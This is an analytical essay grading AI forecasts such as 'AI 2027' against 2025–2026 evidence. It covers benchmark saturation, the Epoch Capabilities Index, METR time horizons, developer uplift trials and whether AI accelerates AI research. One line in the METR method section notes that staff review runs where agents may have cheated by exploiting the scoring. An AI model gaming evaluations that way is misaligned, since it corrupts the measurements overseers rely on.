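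The project found the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate, and its account of mid-2026 much less so. In the mid-2026 account, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, but the project had seen no sign of this. OpenBrain is also supposed to have security good enough to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, but the project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against its own AI agents. It called the scenario's estimate that China lags by about six months basically right, based on an analysis that found a gap of about seven. It also said that the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's computing power still seemed reasonable, but admitted that it didn't have a great sense of the true number, so that prediction should count as unresolved.

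### From a multiplier to a new date

To turn the multiplier into a forecast, the tester divides the remaining wait in the scenario by it:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

In February the project applied a pace of 0.65 to a takeoff that runs through 2027. The takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The end of the takeoff, originally 32 months after publication, moves to the middle of 2029. The takeoff also lengthens from one year to a year and a half.

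The August estimate concerned the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This milestone would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates are consistent with the scenario reaching it around the end of 2026, about 20 months after publication. The superhuman coder, which the scenario dates to March 2027, is a slightly stronger system and would arrive in October 2027 or June 2028 at the same two paces. Comparing forecasts therefore requires checking which milestone each one refers to.

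This calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue. At 75%, August 2026 corresponds to roughly April 2026 in the scenario, eight months before the Automated Coder. If the pace rose to 100% from then on, the Automated Coder would arrive in April 2027, and if it fell to 50%, in December 2027.

The pace could change in either direction. In February, AI Futures Project expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and including this in its model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the scenario's later stages depend on AI doing AI research, which may not be slowed by whatever caused the earlier delays. A takeoff that starts late could therefore still take only as long as the scenario originally predicted.

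The forecasters did not treat the multiplier as their main evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that was the most cautious contributor to the original timelines forecast, has traced how the other contributors' dates moved. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, well beyond the dates that a pace of 65% implies. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland's forward by a similar amount. In August Kokotajlo used the multiplier to move his forecast by only one month.

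In November, METR provided much stronger evidence of a change of pace. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If the estimate describes the start of November, 19 months after the scenario was published, that is a pace of 24/19, or about 1.26. A similar indicator had scored 0.17 in February. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

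Outsiders can't check most of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should get shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

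Ramez Naam, a critic of fast timelines, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used OpenAI's figures on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes inside the company. He found that this length, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would suggest. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. The two findings concern different companies and quantities, so both could be true, but they would give very different pace multipliers.

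### Objections to the method

The AI Futures Project is scoring its own scenario, which could bias the results. It chose which sentences to count as predictions, how to score them and how to average the scores, and it did much of this after the results were in. In February it preferred the average that made *AI 2027* look less accurate, but the lower score was also consistent with the later dates its forecasters had by then adopted, so this choice doesn't show that the scoring was neutral. Publishing a fixed list of predictions and a fixed formula with the scenario would have removed most of the doubt.

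Uplift is the hardest case. Critics of the February grading pointed out that it matters more to a research takeoff than anything else on the list, and that it was moving at only 17% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project replied that the low score came mostly from a mistake about the starting point, and suggested that the grade was "arguably" unfairly harsh. The project had published its scenario before METR released a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. After seeing the trial, the project lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. By its revised figures, uplift rose during the year roughly as predicted, but only to the level the project had originally assumed for the start of the year.

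Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario assumed an uplift of 1.10 in April and predicted 1.25 in December, and that later evidence put the true values at 1.00 and 1.12. Measured from the original starting point, uplift rose by 0.02 instead of the predicted 0.15, a pace of 0.13. Measured from the corrected starting point, it rose by 0.12, a pace of 0.8.

The reply is partly right. A mistaken starting point causes a one-time delay, while a slow pace causes a growing one. A pace of 0.17 after nine months means uplift had covered only a month and a half of the scenario and was seven and a half months behind. If uplift continued at 17% of the predicted speed, a milestone due 20 months after publication would take almost ten years, but if it stayed seven and a half months behind, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027. The delay is still real, though, and restarting the grading from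 the corrected baseline would hide it.

A second grading can help distinguish a late start from a slower pace, because the effect of a fixed delay shrinks over time and the overall multiplier rises towards 1. It also lets the tester calculate the pace since the first grading. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reality had covered about six months of the scenario by the end of 2025. At 75%, it had covered about 12 months by the middle of August 2026. Reality therefore covered roughly six and a half months of the scenario in seven and a half months, a pace of nearly 0.9. This figure is rough because the list of predictions changed between gradings, but it suggests that a late start caused a good part of the early shortfall.

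A single multiplier can also hide large disagreements among the indicators, which in February ranged from 0.17 for uplift to about 1.16 for revenue. If every indicator were at about 0.65, the world would look like a slower version of *AI 2027*. When customers pay more than expected for AI that speeds up research less than expected, the world may be on a different path, closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which useful products spread without a research takeoff. The project's evidence for 2025 fitted that path about as well as it fitted *AI 2027*. The November evidence from Anthropic, if it holds up, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's path much less well.

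Most of the predictions that came due by August 2026 also describe the period before the scenario's sharp acceleration in 2027. Until then the scenario mostly continues existing trends, which people who expect no takeoff can also extrapolate. A good score in this period is evidence that the forecasters understood those trends, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that progress will then accelerate sharply. However good the score is, the likelihood ratio against a rival forecast of slow progress may be close to 1. The project said in February that even the end of 2026 would probably be too early for anyone to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

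Easy predictions create a similar problem in the verbal grading. *AI 2027* describes AI companies training a model to follow a written list of goals and rules. The project admitted that this prediction was "an easy one" and already true in April 2025. It also judged that the prediction about help with biological weapons was on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the risk levels they assign to their models. A reader objected that the companies had done so as a precaution, and that most of the underlying studies tested whether AI helps beginners. There is much less evidence that AI would help beginners enough in a real laboratory to make them dangerous.

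Another reader said the scenario had given him the impression that a company would keep its best coding AI to itself for at least four months, but by early 2026 customers seemed to get new coding agents within about a month. Kokotajlo's team agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this in its grading. These cases don't change the 65% figure, which excludes the verbal grades, but they do weaken the finding that "most qualitative predictions are on pace".

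### Independent trackers and scorecards

Outsiders have mostly graded *AI 2027* as generously as the project graded itself, or more so. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That is a delay of one month in five, or 0.8 times the scenario's pace, though by the post's own account these were the easiest predictions to verify.

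The most systematic outside check, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), is by a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the project. It sorts 53 predictions by their status in April 2026: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. He reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. As with the project's own averages, the result depends heavily on which predictions are counted. Excluding the nine not yet testable raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the emerging ones raises it to 87%.

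He also found that most predictions about what AI can do were running late, while several about its dangers were early, a difference that a single pace figure would hide. In the scenario, an AI becomes able to find large numbers of unknown security flaws by itself in early 2027. Anthropic reported this for Claude Mythos Preview about a year earlier. Only four predictions count as "behind", though, which is a little odd given that most of those about capabilities are late. Some of the late ones presumably count as "emerging".

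His check is not fully independent, because he uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one of his reference points, which makes the two more likely to agree. AI agents also gather the evidence and draft the updates, although he approves every change of status himself.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is harder to grade, because many of its claims have vague dates or none. Nathan Delisle's audit in June 2025, a year after the essay, checked the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. It found the overall pace roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do?* covered the whole essay in March 2026. Claude did most of the analysis, Google's Gemini checked it twice for faults, and Harris wrote the prompts and worked on the presentation.

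The clearest miss in Harris's evaluation was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and the most generous figure at the time was $60 billion. A commenter replied that this was not bad, especially as it wasn't yet April. That was a fair point, because when revenue is growing fast, being 40% short of a target need not mean being 40% too slow. If revenue were tripling every year, it would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in less than six months. It would then reach the target about three months late, having moved at around 0.9 times the predicted rate.

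Commenters also complained that the first version said too little about an arms race between the United States and China, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument. One saw no sign of such a race, while another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but their government was not pushing AI very hard. Harris added a section on China in response. The dispute shows that someone can score many separate claims as correct and still miss the one the argument depends on.

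At the two-year mark in mid-2026, a continuously updated scorecard announced in the comments on *How did Leo do?* listed three predictions as on track: those for AI's capabilities, the growth of effective computing power, and investment. AGI by 2027 and a government-run AI project were still open. It marked as wrong the prediction that freely available models would fade away, since the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leading American systems. The scorecard's maker said he would reopen that question if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

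## Reading benchmark scores and task horizons

Most judgments about whether AI's abilities are on schedule come from benchmark scores, which are easy to misread because a rise of ten percentage points can mean a lot of progress or very little.

### Why one benchmark makes a poor clock

Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while the problems are too hard for any model, climb steeply once models can solve typical ones, and flatten when only very hard or faulty problems remain. If AI's ability rose by the same amount every year, the best score on a benchmark could still be 1.5%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 98.5% in five successive years. Progress would seem to speed up after the second year and slow down after the fourth, even though ability rose steadily throughout.

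The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months later, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones. In June 2026 Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from slightly different tests.

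Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best model available at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% the same day. Changing the harness raised the score more than switching from Opus 5 to Astra did. The foundation uses the standard figure to compare models, but a forecast question about ARC-AGI-3 that didn't specify a harness could resolve either way.

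A benchmark can also have a ceiling well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, the software test on which *AI 2027* got one of its worst grades, has 500 problems. OpenAI audited the 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025.

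Models can score above this ceiling. Epoch AI had put the error rate at only 5–10% before the audit, and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass even a faulty test. Still, flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the scenario's poor grade.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that this leaves no way to draw a long-term trend line. Nobody could forecast scores for the AI of 2027, because the tests hard enough to challenge it didn't exist yet. Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale that avoids this problem.

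### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. No benchmark has to cover the whole history of AI, as long as neighbouring generations of models took some of the same tests. C, suitably rescaled, is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The five imaginary scores above come from this formula, with a steepness of 0.15 and an ability that rises by 14 points a year.

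Fourteen points a year is also roughly how fast the real index has grown lately. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. So the trend has already broken once, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

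A second break would be visible if the rate had doubled in October 2025. The best public score would then have reached about 178 by the time Astra came out, compared with about 165 at the old rate. The actual score was 167. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a similar trend, with growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

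METR's November report on Anthropic found that the company's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The calculation includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

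At least some of the difference has other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic spent much of this period catching up with its rivals, and a company catching up can progress faster than the frontier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal growth would look like an acceleration.

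Public scores in 2027 should largely settle whether the frontier's rate of improvement has doubled. If the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year, the best public score will be about 186 at the end of 2027, and if the rate has doubled, it will be about 204. A single high score would be weak evidence of a break in the trend, since releases are irregular and a new model can be ahead of the trend for a few months. Several high scores in a row, from more than one company, would be much stronger evidence.

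### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures difficulty in human working time, which is easier to grasp than ECI points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets from a collection of tasks to a single number for each model:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own checks of the task.
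2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and METR's staff review any run in which the agent may have cheated by exploiting the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as before, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

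One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k), so a flatter curve means a wider gap between the two. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong when the model came out. The same curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed about 20% of the time on tasks that take a person twelve and a half hours.

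A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, some of which an AI may always complete and others never. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

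METR's task times come from people who have never seen the project. An employee who knows the code may need much less time, so METR suggests reading a "two-hour" task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated how quickly horizons had doubled over different periods:

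| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year therefore greatly affects any extrapolation. Other fits to the same data have given different results. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, put the current rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already took up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. A doubling time of about four months has since become the usual estimate.

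In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages extreme parameters in a fitted curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which uses METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours, down from 5 hours 20 minutes. Even a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at the recent rate.

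A much bigger problem is that METR is running out of tasks that models fail, and it needs plenty of them to find where a model's success rate falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the longest tasks are few and more often have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. In January she had expected a record horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March she thought that was much too low, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

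Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Since May, METR has warned on its page that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider them robust. Going from 11 hours to 270 takes more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

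In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

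### Criticisms of the time horizon

Critics have attacked the human times, the tasks and the arithmetic behind METR's time horizons. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people timed were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as one person typically differs from another. Including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

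The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be affected if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more of its data. For a dated scenario, a 2.3-fold error equals about five months of progress. That could change the grade for a single year, but it doesn't explain a prediction that is off by years.

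Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling is equally hard. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, leading models covered roughly this range between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and o1 (about 40 minutes). If Fithian is right, the raw horizons exaggerate the progress of 2023 and 2024, and the more recent acceleration is greater than it looks on METR's chart.

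The complaint about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer, and METR mostly concedes it. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: software can score every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting levels.

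In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that 50% success is a low bar because unreliability is the main weakness of current AI. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate, and that it would expect the same at higher success rates. It hasn't measured a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. We therefore don't know how fast the horizon has grown at very high reliability.

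Some people expect horizons to grow *superexponentially*, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. *AI 2027* depends on this. METR compared several curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Those data end before most of the recent acceleration, so they can't rule out a superexponential curve.

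### Was AI on the *AI 2027* path at the end of 2026?

In the older of the AI Futures Project's two models, the *AI 2027* path reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(120 / 3.1) ≈ 5.3

That figure was published on 8 May, a little under eight months before the end of December, so horizons would have had to double about every six and a half weeks to reach 120 hours by then. At the observed rate of one doubling every four months, the 5.3 doublings needed would take 21 months, and horizons would reach that length in early 2028.

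A defender of the scenario could fairly object to the starting date, because METR tested Mythos Preview in March. Counting from then allows about eight weeks per doubling. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which cuts the number of doublings to 4.9. Neither change comes close to closing the gap. The gap is much wider under the newer model, whose 2,000 hours are more than nine doublings above the May figure.

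The calculation shows how fast AI would have had to improve after May, but not how fast it did improve. METR's older set of tasks can't measure an 80% horizon of 120 hours, because that would require many tasks that take people several weeks. It couldn't reliably measure an 80% horizon of 20 hours either, since the 50% horizon would then be far above 16 hours. A missing result on METR's chart is therefore about equally likely whether or not the scenario is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. METR also skips some models for lack of time. In August 2026 its page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the best models.

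A tester should mark such a prediction as unresolved and look for a substitute, most obviously the ECI. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's measurements. For the horizon to reach 120 hours by December, the best ECI score would have had to rise by about 26 points after May, almost twice what it normally gains in a year.

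Estimates of this kind put the leading models of autumn 2026 far below 120 hours. Naam's comparisons imply an 80% horizon of roughly 9 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index and got 30 to 40 hours. Both estimates extend the rule of thumb to task lengths where nobody has properly tested it, so they deserve less weight than measurements, but they are still evidence that AI was behind the scenario on this indicator.

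Early verdicts can also overstate how far a forecast has missed. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the published *AI 2027* graph showed 4 hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach that by then. None did, but Mythos Preview came close a few months later, so the shortfall that looked large in August 2025 turned out to be a delay of several months.

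### What forecasters got right in 2025

The survey that expected too much of SWE-bench Verified in 2025 came from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and opened at the end of 2024. Of the 421 people who answered, most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their predictions with the results:

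| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

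The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column covers respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, each figure would be about 80%.

The respondents' least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because some thought companies would withhold high scores on a hacking test to avoid more scrutiny. Their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. The starting figure was out of date, but even with a better one, the two- to threefold growth that many assumed would have produced no more than about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when the result was around 0.6%.

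People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect high scores and still expect slow automation, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, so a good record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence for a forecaster's takeoff date.

### From benchmark tasks to jobs

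OpenAI designed its benchmark GDPval to narrow the gap between tests and real work. Hundreds of experts helped write realistic tasks from a wide range of American occupations. Shortly after it came out, GPT-5.2 reached parity with human experts, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this mismatch to a limitation that GDPval shares with nearly all benchmarks. Researchers need to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, which real work often lacks.

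In February 2026, the Epoch researcher who wrote that analysis gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data, but after about forty comments from him it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude struggled with copying and pasting, while ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

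The copying task would be easiest for most people, but AI did worst at it. METR's follow-up work had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to about three minutes. However, these horizons were growing about as fast as the main ones. The researcher gave AI an even chance of rebuilding the website by late 2027, copying the article unaided by mid-2028, and writing the article by about the end of 2028. Much better models have come out since his trial.

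METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for research, where people have to decide what is worth doing before they can check whether it worked.

The best figures on real work come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from the company's data that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. For Google he gets 9 minutes. He estimates that the 80% horizons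 inferred from the ECI are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times too long for Google's.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four success rates suggests why METR finds rapid growth and Naam very little. If each of the two ranges of task length is represented by its midpoint, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The estimate is rough, because both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

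As the Epoch researcher says himself, he would keep his job even if AI could reliably do all three of his tasks. He would spend his time on whatever AI still did badly. If Claude wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, for instance, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. People rarely notice such bottlenecks until they reach them, so if someone lists a job's tasks and predicts that the job will end when AI can do the last one, the predicted date will probably be too early.

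## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

Research speed should distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one better than any other indicator, because only a fast takeoff requires AI to speed up the development of better AI. AI products could sell well and test scores could keep climbing in either case.

Outsiders can see very little of how AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, but Anthropic points out that no public benchmark can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

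### From faster coding to faster progress

People use "speed-up" for three different quantities. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up programming. *Research-labour uplift* is the same factor for everything a researcher does, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. The *speed of progress* is how fast AI models improve.

A large coding uplift can speed up AI progress only slightly. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the time it used to, so her research-labour uplift is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. She also needs computing power for experiments, and working faster doesn't give her more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve √1.56 = 1.25 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* also assumes, and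 the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress is therefore (1.25 + 1)/2, or about 1.12 times as fast.

In this example, doubling the speed of progress would require algorithms to improve three times as fast, which would take a research-labour uplift of nine. Faster coding alone could never provide that, because even infinitely fast coding would give an uplift of only 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If AI has doubled a company's speed of progress, either it helps with much more than coding or the bottlenecks are weaker than I have assumed.

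Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, thinks the uplift from coding agents is already large. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In one such model, researchers can partly make up for limited thinking time by writing more code. Under that model, someone who used to spend 40% of her time coding would have an uplift of 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

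Others at METR disagree with him. A LessWrong commenter on Kwa's argument noted that if half of a researcher's time goes to other work, and each piece of code still requires as much of that work, code output can at most double. An eightfold increase means this strict bottleneck doesn't hold or much of the extra code is worth little. Another comment described something like the second case, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. The assumption of equal quality looks like the weak point, since code that takes almost no effort to write is worth writing even when it helps only slightly.

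### Trials and staff surveys

METR has run the most careful experiments on coding uplift, the factor by which AI changes coding speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for (METR, 2026). In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84.

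The second study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less. These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the second study underestimates the benefit, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

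A forum reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. It deliberately favoured high values and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. METR warns that the true figure could be much higher among developers who chose not to take part. Neither study covers researchers at AI companies, who use newer models and far more computing power.

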